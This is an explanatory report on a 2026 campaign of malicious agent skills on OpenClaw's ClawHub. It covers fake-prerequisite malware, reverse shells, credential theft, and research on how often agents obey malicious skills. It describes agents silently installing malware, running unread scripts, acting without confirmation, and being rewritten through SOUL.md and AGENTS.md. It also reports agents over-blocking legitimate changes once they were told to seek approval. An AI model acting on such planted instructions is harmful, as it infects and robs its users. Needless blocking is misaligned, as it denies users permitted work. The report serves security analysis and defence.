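The server replied with a command that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands on it. AMOS collects a fixed set of data, but a person with a reverse shell can explore the machine, install more malware or move to other machines on the network. The server was still active when Koi's researchers contacted it. They think the attacker put the line deep in the code because reviewers tend to focus on what happens during installation.

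Guo and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator with a reverse shell that was functionally identical to one in a malicious PyPI package, with only the attacker's address changed. The package ran its code during installation, whereas the skill ran it when the agent performed a calculation. An attacker can also disguise harmful steps as part of a skill's normal work, for example by describing reading passwords as "authentication setup" and copying files as synchronisation.

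The skill rankaj posed as a weather assistant, and Antiy CERT says that it did fetch weather data from a genuine service. It also read OpenClaw's .env file, which Trend Micro's AMOS variant had ignored, and sent the contents to a public website that developers use for testing. The attacker needed no infostealer or command server. Unit 42 describes a group of Polymarket skills from one publisher that were nearly as simple and sent cryptocurrency keys through Telegram.

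Direct theft of this kind is rare in the large samples but more prominent elsewhere. Guo and colleagues classified 33 of their 703 skills as credential theft and 18 as theft of other data. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 malicious skills with a harmless cover story, and only 34 were malicious installers. Some of the others searched the computer for .env files, private keys and cloud credentials. The share of fake prerequisites in a sample evidently depends a good deal on how many near-copies from the big campaigns it contains.

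One skill in the 2026 study, presented as a stock-analysis tool, sent every request through a server that the attacker controlled. The attacker could read the user's questions, portfolio details and any login tokens sent with them. A single line in the skill's settings redirected the requests, so there was no malicious program to find.

Guo and colleagues also found 12 skills, 1.7% of their sample, that attacked the agent more than the computer. In two of them, the attackers tried to rewrite the agent's stated purpose, and in one of those two they used a script to direct the agent to collect other agents' instructions and spread to them. Another skill, project-init, changed Claude Code's settings so that each new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

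## Was it the user or the AI agent that was deceived?

Sources disagree about whether the 575 skills deceived the user, the agent or both. SecurityWeek reports that the attacks "do not compromise AI agents" but trick users into downloading malicious files. The same article quotes Acronis as saying that attackers use indirect prompt injection to "embed hidden instructions that can be executed by AI systems without user awareness". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the AI system will read instead of entering them directly. Cyber Security News's account of Acronis's findings calls the agents "unwitting intermediaries".

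Trend Micro gives both answers in one paragraph. It first says that attackers have moved from deceiving people to manipulating agents into installing the malware, then describes a shift from prompt injection to "using the AI itself as a trusted intermediary to ...".

Some of this disagreement is over whether the term "prompt injection" includes text that an agent is supposed to obey. Guo and colleagues use the term both ways. They report that prompt injection is nearly absent from their set of 703 malicious skills, even though most of those skills have a fake prerequisite. Yet their main example of prompt injection is a Google Workspace skill with a fake prerequisite.

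Acronis's word "hidden" also doesn't describe these skills well. The attackers displayed the false requirement prominently so that readers would notice it, and it was hidden only from users who never opened SKILL.md.

A more useful question is who ran the attackers' command, because that determines which protections could have worked.

### Three ways one skill could infect a computer

The skill "yahoofinance", which the account jordanprater published on ClawHub, shows how the same text can deceive a person or an agent. Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce its installation notice, in which the attacker claimed that the finance functions needed a utility called openclawcli. The attacker told Windows users to download an archive and run the program inside, and Mac users to visit a web page and run its command in Terminal. The attacker also warned that stock data would not work without the utility.

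A user could have read this notice on ClawHub and followed it. The agent plays no part in such an infection, so a more careful model or stricter OpenClaw settings would not have prevented it.

A user could also have installed the skill without reading it and later asked the agent for a share price. The agent would open SKILL.md, find the requirement and tell the user to install openclawcli, and the user would do so. Suwansathit and colleagues think the attack worked this way. They argue that OpenClaw treated the skill's text like the owner's own instructions, so the agent passed on the false requirement with the same authority, and the user trusted the agent. The user then ran the command outside OpenClaw, so none of OpenClaw's restrictions on commands applied.

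In the summary at the start of their paper, they instead write that the skill ran its malware "entirely within the LLM context". A model's context is only text, so a program can't run there. Their detailed account, in which the user runs the command, is more believable and matches the wording of the notice. But it is a reconstruction from the skill's text and OpenClaw's design, not a record of an actual infection.

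The agent could also have carried out the instructions itself. The attacker wrote them for a person, but an agent with access to the command line can download an archive, unpack it and start a program. On Windows, it could have completed the installation without the user's help. On a Mac, the AMOS samples from this campaign still showed a fake password prompt, so the attack depended on deceiving the user even if the agent had done everything up to that point.

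### Two models, three reactions

Trend Micro tested two models with a similar skill that required installing "OpenClawCLI" from a website. When OpenClaw used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model detected the trick and stopped the installation. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install what it called a "driver".

So with GPT-4o alone, the skill could work through either the agent's actions or the user's. Trend Micro does not report how many times it ran the test or which OpenClaw settings it used, so the results show what can happen but not how often. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was already old at the time, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 too.

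Trend Micro adds that the agent could run the command itself, without the user copying anything, if its model was capable enough to use the tool but did not treat outside links as suspicious. A more capable agent can therefore be more dangerous unless it is also more cautious.

An agent that refused every installation instruction like those in the malicious skills would also refuse to set up some legitimate ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March. They estimate that 910 of them, about 2%, had a risky installation instruction somewhere in SKILL.md, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Their study was about careless skill authors rather than criminals.

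### How often agents obey malicious skills

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to real use. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending out a passport scan, refunding customers without permission or deleting the agent's own files. They tested four models, each on 12 skills with malicious text in SKILL.md and 14 with malicious code in a script, and repeated every test five times.

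An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. The first column of results shows how often the agent did so at a plain request, with no malicious skill or other tampering:

| Model | No tampering | Malicious text in SKILL.md | Malicious script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
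| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 100% |

The success of the text attacks depended heavily on the model. They worked in 2 of 60 runs with Opus 4.6 and 45 of 60 with Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company. The scripts worked almost every time because most models ran them without reading them. In one test, a skill for looking up internet addresses had a harmless SKILL.md and a script that returned the right answer while deleting the agent's workspace in the background. GPT-5.4 did better than the others because it sometimes read the script first and refused to run it.

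The scripts arguably did not deceive the model, since it never saw the malicious part. It treated the skill as a whole as trustworthy, as the user had when installing it.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, tested programming agents instead of OpenClaw. They added malicious instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills, in 202 combinations of instruction and task. Some of the instructions were ones an agent should never follow, such as deleting the whole file system, encrypting the user's files for ransom or downloading and running a remote script. In single attempts, the agents carried out these openly harmful instructions at the following rates:

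| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |

Other instructions in the test could be legitimate in some workplaces. One told the agent to back up every edited presentation to a "central server", which belonged to the attacker. The agents followed these instructions more often, 41% to 79% of the time depending on the model.

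The position of an instruction in the file made a large difference. When Schmotz and colleagues tried each of 36 openly harmful instructions in five positions, GPT-5.2 obeyed 38.9% of them at least once. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 18.3% above, which comes from a larger set, but it suggests that an attacker who publishes many variants of a skill, as the ClawHub attackers did, gets more than one chance to deceive an agent.

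In *SkillJect* (2026), however, malicious instructions written plainly into SKILL.md failed every time, in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. The wording of the instructions probably explains much of the difference from experiments in which agents complied more often, so no single percentage can describe how often agents follow malicious skills.

The agent software matters as well as the model. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) found Google's Gemini CLI much easier to exploit than Qwen Code, a similar tool for Alibaba's models. The paper's attack success rate includes runs in which the agent only showed an intention to run the harmful command.

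*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes 91 malicious tasks, ten of them built from real ClawHub skills with many downloads. In each, the user made an ordinary request and the harmful step was part of the skill's normal procedure. The models often finished the requested task and treated the harmful step as routine. A fake prerequisite works in much the same way, because installing a program looks like part of the setup.

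The few results for somewhat newer models are mixed. In *TRUSS* (2026), attacks through skills succeeded in 72 of 155 test cases (46%) with GPT-5.4 and 60 (39%) with GPT-5.5. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tested whether an AI attacker could deceive personal agents by social engineering, without skills. The attacker succeeded in 11.7% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash.

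Newer models have superseded all the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in these experiments, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. The rates are still useful for judging what happened in early 2026, when the people installing the malicious skills were using models of roughly this age, but they are a poor guide to how the models of December 2026 would react.

A more serious problem with applying these results to ClawHub is that Wang, Tu and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the agent asked the user for confirmation or more information. That makes sense for an unauthorised refund, because the user can say no. But with a fake prerequisite, an agent that asks the user to install openclawcli is delivering the attack, so a cautious agent could score well on such a test and still help to infect the user's computer.

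### What approval prompts change

An approval prompt shows the user an action the agent proposes and waits for permission. Of the kinds of security control that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines, only approval prompts pause the agent for a human decision. Most of the 15 systems it surveys ask for approval of one command or call at a time. By default, OpenClaw didn't ask at all, so an agent that decided to run the attackers' command could do so immediately.

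A prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the agent, but only if the user recognised the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports had both problems. A request to run a Python setup file, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains. These incidents weren't about malicious skills, but a skill with a malicious script would produce the same kind of prompt.

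Approval prompts don't protect the user when the agent passes on the false requirement and the user runs the command in Terminal. The agent has only written a message, so OpenClaw has no action to submit for approval.

The experiments tested written warnings and rules more than real people's decisions. Schmotz and colleagues added a warning to the agent's instructions that the disputed action violated policy. Across three models combined, the attack success rate fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. Wang, Tu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a set of safety principles, including one to confirm before acting on external systems. Attacks through skills still succeeded 75.4% of the time, down from 88.5%. A confirmation rule can't do much about a malicious script, because the agent doesn't detect anything that needs confirming.

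### Skills that change an agent's later behaviour

Some skills were clearly aimed at the agent. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), published on 5 February, describes five skills that used techniques other than the fake prerequisites described in VirusTotal's first post. They include the Polymarket skill with a reverse shell and the weather skill that stole API keys.

A second weather skill, evilweather, offered a one-line command that displayed a real forecast and then added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine. A person or agent checking the result would have seen only the weather. VirusTotal considers the skill a proof of concept. The attack works only if the machine accepts remote logins and the attacker can reach it.

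The other two skills changed the agent's future behavior. One, wake-up, was presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. Its author instructed agents to recruit others, counted the "infections" and had each agent contact a server every four hours for new instructions. VirusTotal thinks it was an art project or a social experiment. A criminal could use the same method to make an agent recommend malware to its owner or to other agents.

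Devinism's author called the skill "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer added text to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, two files in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and rules. OpenClaw loads these files whenever the agent runs, so the added text influences the agent even when it isn't using the skill. Deleting the skill may leave the text behind. Antivirus software has little to detect because no malicious program needs to keep running.

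The text in devinism was apparently harmless, but VirusTotal warns that an attacker could use the same method to tell the agent to always run commands without asking. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* also found that attackers could alter SOUL.md and use scheduled tasks to keep their changes in place.

Wang, Tu and colleagues measured the effect of such changes. They planted malicious text in the files that define an agent's identity, its rules and its owner's profile, then made an ordinary-looking request in a new session. The agents took the harmful action in 60.8% to 93.1% of cases, with the lowest rate for Opus 4.6 and the highest for Sonnet 4.5.

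The researchers also told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their identity or memory files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the agents had become cautious about every change and could not tell which ones were malicious. They stopped making most legitimate changes too, and no model made more than 13.2% of these.

In these cases, the attacker can reasonably be said to have compromised the agent. But devinism relied on someone running its installer first, and its author told users to do so. Skills that altered an agent's lasting instructions were rare, and Unit 42 found only two that exploited agents for money without malware.

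### Which explanation fits the 575 skills

The best evidence is on hightower6eu, the account behind more than half of the skills. In all 314 of its skills that VirusTotal analysed, the setup steps required users to download and run outside code. The attackers wrote these steps for a person who could choose an operating system, open Terminal and paste a command. That person could have read the instructions directly or heard about the requirement from the agent.

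The evidence about the text of the skills from the second large account, sakaen736jih, is less direct. Guo and colleagues attribute 81% of the 703 skills they studied, or about 570, to two accounts, probably the same two that Acronis found. Only 96 skills in the whole sample had no fake prerequisite. Even if all 96 came from these two accounts, more than 470 of the accounts' skills would have had a fake prerequisite. The few skills from the smaller accounts could have worked differently.

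Antiy CERT also says the campaign tricked users, and the fake password box on Macs is further evidence that the attackers expected to deceive a person. SecurityWeek's account therefore fits the evidence better than Acronis's emphasis on hidden prompt injection. But SecurityWeek goes too far if it means that the agents were never deceived. Trend Micro showed that an agent could install the malware itself, and an agent that passes on a false requirement to the user has also accepted it as true.

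The skills' text cannot show how often the agent ran the command, told the user to run it or was not involved. Investigators would need records from infected machines, such as victims' OpenClaw session histories, and the published analyses of the campaign contain none. The analyses also don't report which models the victims used, which could have affected the outcome. The same skill might have deceived an agent running GPT-4o but not one running Opus 4.5, though the attack could still have succeeded if the user followed the instructions anyway.

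## How many malicious skills were there, and how many people were harmed?

At least 627 different malicious skills had appeared on ClawHub by 20 April 2026. Nobody has published a count of the victims.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached the figure of 627 by collecting 66,157 ClawHub skills and using a program to pick out 2,473 suspicious ones. The researchers ran these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, then reviewed the evidence by hand. In a test on 117 known malicious skills, the program missed about 5% on average, so the true total in their collection is probably somewhat higher than 627.

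Other published totals range from 49 to 1,184. Koi (2026), OpenSourceMalware, Antiy CERT and Acronis each published one, and SlowMist, a blockchain security company, reported 472. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) gives a percentage but no total. *Technical Report*, by researchers at the security company Snyk, and *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, give the two lowest early counts.

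Two later counts cover far more skills. *MalSkills* (2026) examined ClawHub and six other registries. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, released the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | What the authors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Every skill then on ClawHub, with each finding checked by a researcher |
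| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Not given | 386 | – | Skills from seven suspicious accounts |
| *Technical Report* | 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Skills confirmed by hand, including deleted ones |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | "Likely malicious" skills, judged against a list of AI security risks |
| SlowMist | Early 2026 | – | 472 | – | Malicious ClawHub skills |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not given | Not given | About 17% | Skills showing malicious behaviour |
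| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Not given | 1,184 | – | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% | Running total as ClawHub grew |
| *MalSkills* | March | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% | Skills from seven registries, confirmed by hand |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | ClawHub skills confirmed by hand |
| Acronis | 30 April | Not given | 575 | – | Skills from 13 accounts |
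| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Latest public versions that the automated review called malicious |

### Why the totals differ

ClawHub grew so fast that the malicious share in one month is a poor guide to the share in the next. Xiong and Zhang (2026) estimate in *After the Party* that it had 33,399 listings on 20 March, and they found 65,175 on 22 June. This growth accounts for most of the fall in the malicious share from 12% to under 1%. The two largest malicious accounts published 552 of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Those 552 skills are 0.8% of Zhao and colleagues' sample, but they would have made up 19% of the registry that Koi examined at the start of February.

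The counts also differ in whether they include deleted skills. Koi examined what was on ClawHub at the time. Snyk used a copy from 3 February, which had 3,984 skills. Two days later Antiy CERT found only 3,498 on the site, because ClawHub had removed a large number of malicious ones. Koc and colleagues examined the public registry at the end of May, when most of the winter's malicious skills were gone, so their count of 206 doesn't show how many there had been in total.

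Zhao and colleagues describe the skills they collected in April as publicly available, but 354 of them came from hightower6eu, an account that ClawHub had already deleted by early February, according to OpenSourceMalware. These 354 were probably archived copies from the registry's GitHub repository. Acronis published similar numbers for the same accounts ten days after Zhao and colleagues' collection date, which makes it more likely that Acronis was also counting archived skills.

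The definition of "malicious" matters most for the smaller counts. *ClawdPwned* includes a skill called buy-anything, which collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own, and another that uses several accounts to manipulate Reddit votes. A shopping agent needs payment details, so calling buy-anything malicious is partly a judgement about risk. The abstract gives the most common problems as percentages, such as 92.4% for disclosure of sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives 92.4%, so the percentages must describe some other set.

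Even carefully reviewed counts include borderline cases. Snyk's 76 "highly malicious" skills include two from an account called pepe276 that Snyk's researchers said took "no malicious action per se". The skills inserted hidden characters into the agent's messages and tried to make it ignore its safety rules. OpenSourceMalware's 386 include at least one skill, tesla-skill, that the team listed as not malicious at the time but suspected because of its misleading name.

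Koc and colleagues used an AI model, almost always GPT-5.5, to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The model labelled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. "Suspicious" includes skills that take on a lot of authority for legitimate reasons, so the two groups' combined 38% share of ClawHub does not measure how much of it was dangerous. The researchers say explicitly that their data are not meant to estimate how common malicious skills are.

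Some counts, including Snyk's 76 malicious skills, are low because the reviews were not finished. Snyk's researchers write that they did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The scanner found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, which would be more than 400 in a sample of this size. Koi had probably already identified many of those as malicious.

### One account with 334, 354 or 677 skills

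The account hightower6eu shows how the method changes the result. These are the published figures for it and two other accounts:

| Source | hightower6eu | sakaen736jih | zaycv |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware, early February | 354 | – | 8 |
| Bitdefender, early February | – | 199 | – |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 677 | 390 | 19 |
| Acronis, 30 April | 334 | 199 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April collection | 354 | 198 | 20 |

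Antiy CERT's figures for the first two accounts are nearly double everyone else's. Zhao and colleagues searched a later and much larger collection and again found 354 and 198 skills from these accounts, which makes it less likely that Antiy CERT found hundreds that the others missed.

A more likely explanation is that Antiy CERT counted each version of a skill separately. When a publisher changes a skill, they upload a new version, and the registry keeps the old one. Antiy CERT counted "packages" in the registry's history, and its descriptions of individual packages include a version number. An average of just under two versions per skill would produce almost exactly its totals for both accounts. Antiy CERT does not say whether it removed repeated versions, so this is an inference.

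Counting every version of a skill separately can nearly triple the total. Koc and colleagues started with 187,423 registry records of public skill files but had only 67,478 skills after keeping just the latest version of each. Snyk's researchers avoided this problem by counting each combination of author and skill name once, but they still counted a copy under a new name or from a new author as a separate skill.

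So 354 is the best figure for the number of individual skills from hightower6eu. Acronis's 334 is close, and 677 is probably a correct count of something else.

The date of each list explains more of the difference in zaycv's skill counts. OpenSourceMalware's list had 8 skills from the account, and later lists had 19 or 20. Snyk was still finding new ones in the first days of February.

### Why nobody should add the totals

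Most of the counts cover the same skills. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 copies of a fake updater from hightower6eu, each with a different random ending to its name, and 26 of them are also on Koi's list. Adding the totals from OpenSourceMalware, Antiy CERT and Acronis gives 2,145, but that sum counts hightower6eu's roughly 354 skills as 1,365.

The malicious skills Bitdefender found overlap with the other counts too. YouTube skills make up 16.5% of them and 16.7% of Koi's, Ethereum and Bitcoin tools make up 5.2% of Bitdefender's and 5.3% of Koi's, and Google Workspace skills make up about 5% of both. The two companies were evidently looking at much the same campaign. But Bitdefender's 17% can't be converted to a total without the number of skills it examined. That number would be about 2,000 if Bitdefender found the same 341 malicious skills as Koi, or about 3,200 if it also counted the 199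 from sakaen736jih.

No single list contains all the others, however. OpenSourceMalware attributes 16 skills to the account jordanprater, while Antiy CERT attributes 10 packages to it. For hightower6eu, Antiy CERT has the higher count. Bitdefender's examples include two skills from the account devbd1, which neither of the other two companies includes in its breakdown by account. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries.

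Merging the lists and removing the duplicates would give a better total. Guo and colleagues, who built on earlier reports, came closest to doing this and counted 703 skills. Their count, Zhao and colleagues' 627 and Koi's 824 are the most comparable figures for ClawHub. Judging by these, researchers had probably identified between 600 and 850 different malicious skills there by the spring, most of them near-copies from two accounts.

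### Errors in later reports

The most misleading number came from Snyk's (2026) announcement of its study, whose headline mentioned "1467 Malicious Payloads". Snyk had found 1,467 skills, 36.8% of its sample, with at least one security issue, including legitimate skills that handled passwords carelessly or read untrusted web pages. It confirmed only 76 skills, 1.9% of the sample, as malicious. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, then misreported the share of skills with security issues as a "36.8% malicious-skill rate".

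*SkillGate* (2026) describes Antiy CERT's 1,184 packages as roughly 20% of the skills listed on ClawHub. That would require about 5,900 listed skills, but Antiy CERT found 3,498. Dividing by 3,498 would not give a much better estimate, because many of the 1,184 packages were no longer listed and a good part of them were probably repeated versions.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) makes several mistakes in one paragraph. It attributes Koi's count of 824 malicious skills to Bitdefender, and Antiy CERT's name for the skills, "Trojan/OpenClaw.PolySkill", to Koi. It also attributes 354 of the 1,184 packages to hightower6eu, which combines OpenSourceMalware's figure for the account with Antiy CERT's total.

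Their account also makes the campaign appear to grow steadily from 341 skills to 824 and then 1,184. But Antiy CERT published the 1,184 figure on 5 February, 11 days before Koi raised its own count to 824. The two companies used different methods, so the three figures can't be combined to show growth over time.

### What the download figures mean

OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills in early February, an average of about 20 per skill. More than 30 skills with names resembling ClawHub's had over 3,000 downloads between them, or about 100 each, while more than 60 YouTube skills had just over 400, or about seven each. If the numbers are genuine, people looking for ClawHub's own tool seem to have been the easiest to attract.

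A smaller account, moonshine-100rze, had twice as many downloads. Antiy CERT found 60 of its packages still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in all, an average of nearly 240 each. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one skill, clawdhub1, which was still available after ClawHub had removed the original on 3 February.

These figures don't show how many computers were infected, partly because some of the downloads may be fake. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the popularity of a backdoored skill, and that the false numbers led to real downloads. An outsider looking at the total could not have told the real downloads from the fake ones. Snyk's researchers also warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills that had high counts before being removed.

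Several security companies collected all or most of the registry in the same week to examine the skills. The 575 skills averaged only 20 downloads each, so researchers and automated scanners could account for a noticeable part of the total if ClawHub counted their downloads. One user could also have downloaded several near-copies of the same skill.

Even a genuine download usually did not infect anyone by itself, because the user or the agent still had to install the fake prerequisite. Some users would have ignored the instruction to install it or become suspicious.

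The download counter could also miss victims, because a person could follow the instructions on a skill's public page and install the malware without downloading the skill. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention, not use, and they left ClawHub's separate installation counter out of part of their analysis because it undercounts. There were probably far fewer infections than downloads, but the published figures don't establish even an upper limit.

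Better evidence would be the command server's logs, GitHub's records of who downloaded the Windows archive, or an antivirus company's count of the customers on whose machines it blocked the malware. None of the companies that counted the skills has published any of these.

### Known victims

Bitdefender reports "hundreds of detected cases" of OpenClaw in corporate environments. This is the closest figure to a count of affected organisations, but it is not evidence of infections, because an employee who installed the agent on a work computer would count as a case without ever having used a malicious skill. An agent with access to work accounts is still a risk to companies if someone later adds a malicious skill.

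In its report's timeline entry for 30 January, Antiy CERT claims that users had downloaded malicious skills thousands of times and that the skills had infected Windows and Mac computers. Antiy CERT labels the timeline as AI-generated and gives no source for the entry. The date is also hard to believe because, according to the same timeline, the mass uploads began on 31 January, and only a few malicious skills were online before then.

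None of the companies that examined the skills names a victim, describes a confirmed theft or estimates the money lost. Koi, OpenSourceMalware and Bitdefender explain what the malware could steal, but some of their sentences are easy to misread as reports of actual thefts. For example, OpenSourceMalware's statement that the malicious commands steal exchange keys and wallet keys describes the malware's purpose.

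There may have been victims even though none have been named. Bitdefender notes that victims may not realise what has happened until their money is gone. By then, someone who had installed a dozen skills and other programs might not know which one was responsible. People who do find out have little reason to announce it, and a company might prefer to keep quiet.

The skills very likely infected some people's computers. The malware worked when researchers ran it, the listings were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, and O'Reilly's experiment had shown that OpenClaw users would install a popular skill from a stranger. But the evidence is consistent with anywhere from a few dozen victims to several thousand.

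### The people behind the accounts

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, and the research and press coverage report no arrests or charges. The number of attackers is also unknown. The malicious skills came from seven accounts in OpenSourceMalware's count, 12 in Antiy CERT's and 13 in Acronis's.

Some of the accounts were clearly connected. OpenSourceMalware found that zaycv had bookmarked projects by aslaep123, and that zaycv's skills included instructions to download files from aslaep123's GitHub account. The skills in OpenSourceMalware's list shared a command server, and Bitdefender found that the 199 skills from sakaen736jih used the same one. Two more GitHub accounts, hedefbari and Ddoy233, hosted the Windows malware for hightower6eu's skills. However, Antiy CERT says the relationships among the attackers need further analysis.

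The simplest explanation is that one group published most of the skills through many accounts, but a shared server does not prove it. Several criminals could have cooperated, or bought the same malware and hosting from one supplier. A few skills seem unrelated to the main campaign. For example, the fake weather assistant rankaj and the two Polymarket skills with a reverse shell did not use the campaign's command server.

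The account names are little help in finding the owners. Li and colleagues' study of the skill format notes that no skill marketplace linked publishers to a verified identity, so nothing distinguished these accounts in advance from those of honest new publishers. The Mac malware, AMOS, is also little help because many criminals rent it.

OpenSourceMalware and Antiy CERT both conclude that the attackers wanted money, and the skills' disguises support this. Bitdefender classified 54% of the malicious skills it found as cryptocurrency tools, whose users were likely to have something worth stealing on the same computer.

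## How did OpenClaw respond, and did screening work?

OpenClaw began scanning every skill on ClawHub on 7 February 2026, eleven days after the mass uploads started. Most of the early malicious skills were gone by spring, and later studies of the registry did not find a second campaign of that size. But the scanners missed some skills, including two in May that used the same fake prerequisite as the winter campaign.

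### Reports, bans and Steinberger's reply

At first ClawHub relied on people to find malicious skills, and it was slow to act on OpenSourceMalware's warnings. After the first public reports, OpenClaw let signed-in users flag suspicious skills, according to The Hacker News. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had flagged, and each user could have up to 20 open flags.

Those limits might have suited a registry with an occasional bad skill, but the account hightower6eu alone had published 354 malicious ones. Users would have had to file 1,416 reports to hide them all, which would have taken at least 71 people, each using their full allowance. ClawHub deleted the account in early February, which was much quicker, but its owner could still return with any GitHub account that was at least a week old.

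Steinberger replied publicly on 7 February in an announcement he signed with Bernardo Quintero of VirusTotal and Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's new security adviser. They wrote that attackers had already tried to exploit AI agent platforms, and that OpenClaw was "not waiting for this to become a bigger problem". The announcement did not mention the hundreds of malicious skills that researchers had already found on ClawHub.

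The team was also dealing with many other security reports. In a later post, Steinberger wrote that people had filed 1,309 reports of flaws in the OpenClaw software between 10 January and 30 April, and that the team had closed 746 of them as invalid. This workload may help explain the slow response to warnings about skills, although Steinberger doesn't make that connection.

### How VirusTotal checked a skill

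Under the February arrangement, ClawHub packed a skill's files into a ZIP archive with a small file recording the publisher and version history. It calculated the archive's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If VirusTotal already had an AI analysis of an archive with that fingerprint, ClawHub received the result immediately. Otherwise, it uploaded the archive for a new scan.

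The fingerprint saved time, but it could not be used to identify the same malicious skill uploaded from another account. The archive included the publisher's details, so the copy would have had a different fingerprint.

In a new scan, VirusTotal ran the files through about 70 antivirus engines, which look mainly for known malware. Code Insight, VirusTotal's AI review, covered SKILL.md and any scripts or other files mentioned in it. The review checked whether the skill would download and run outside code, read sensitive data or give the agent unsafe instructions.

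ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight classified as benign. It left suspicious skills available with a warning and blocked downloads of malicious ones. The scan started only after publication, so users may have been able to download a new skill before it was classified.

ClawHub also rescanned all active skills every day, which could catch malware that antivirus companies had only just learned to recognise. Rescanning was less useful against skills that sent users to an outside web page, which the attacker could edit at any time.

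OpenClaw's announcement acknowledged that the scanning was "not a silver bullet". It warned that a skill could tell an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful without matching any virus signature. A carefully written prompt injection would not be in a database of known threats either. The announcement told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

Fake prerequisites illustrate the problem. VirusTotal wrote of hightower6eu's Yahoo Finance skill that "the malware is the workflow", so detecting such skills depended mostly on Code Insight. VirusTotal had already labelled one such skill benign.

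### ClawScan, NVIDIA and Tencent

OpenClaw soon added its own review system, ClawScan, in which an AI model makes the final decision. The first version was closed-source and used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenClaw prompted Codex to look for risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security.

On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose scanner, SkillSpector, combines fixed rules with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. SkillSpector can't block a skill by itself. ClawScan classifies each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious based on SkillSpector's findings, VirusTotal's results, OpenClaw's own rule-based scanner and the publisher's history.

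Under the June process, ClawScan reviews a skill before it appears in the catalogue, which closes the gap between publication and review. ClawHub also gives each skill a Skill Card, a summary of who published it, what it can do, where it came from and what ClawScan found. Cryptographic signing, which would let users check that nobody had altered a skill since its review, was still a proposal at the time.

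OpenClaw has since released the review software as open source. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) invites researchers who find a malicious skill on ClawHub to report it privately and propose settings that would catch it. Maintainers test accepted proposals on a public set of skills. In the July version, ClawHub used SkillSpector and the rule-based scanner, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge.

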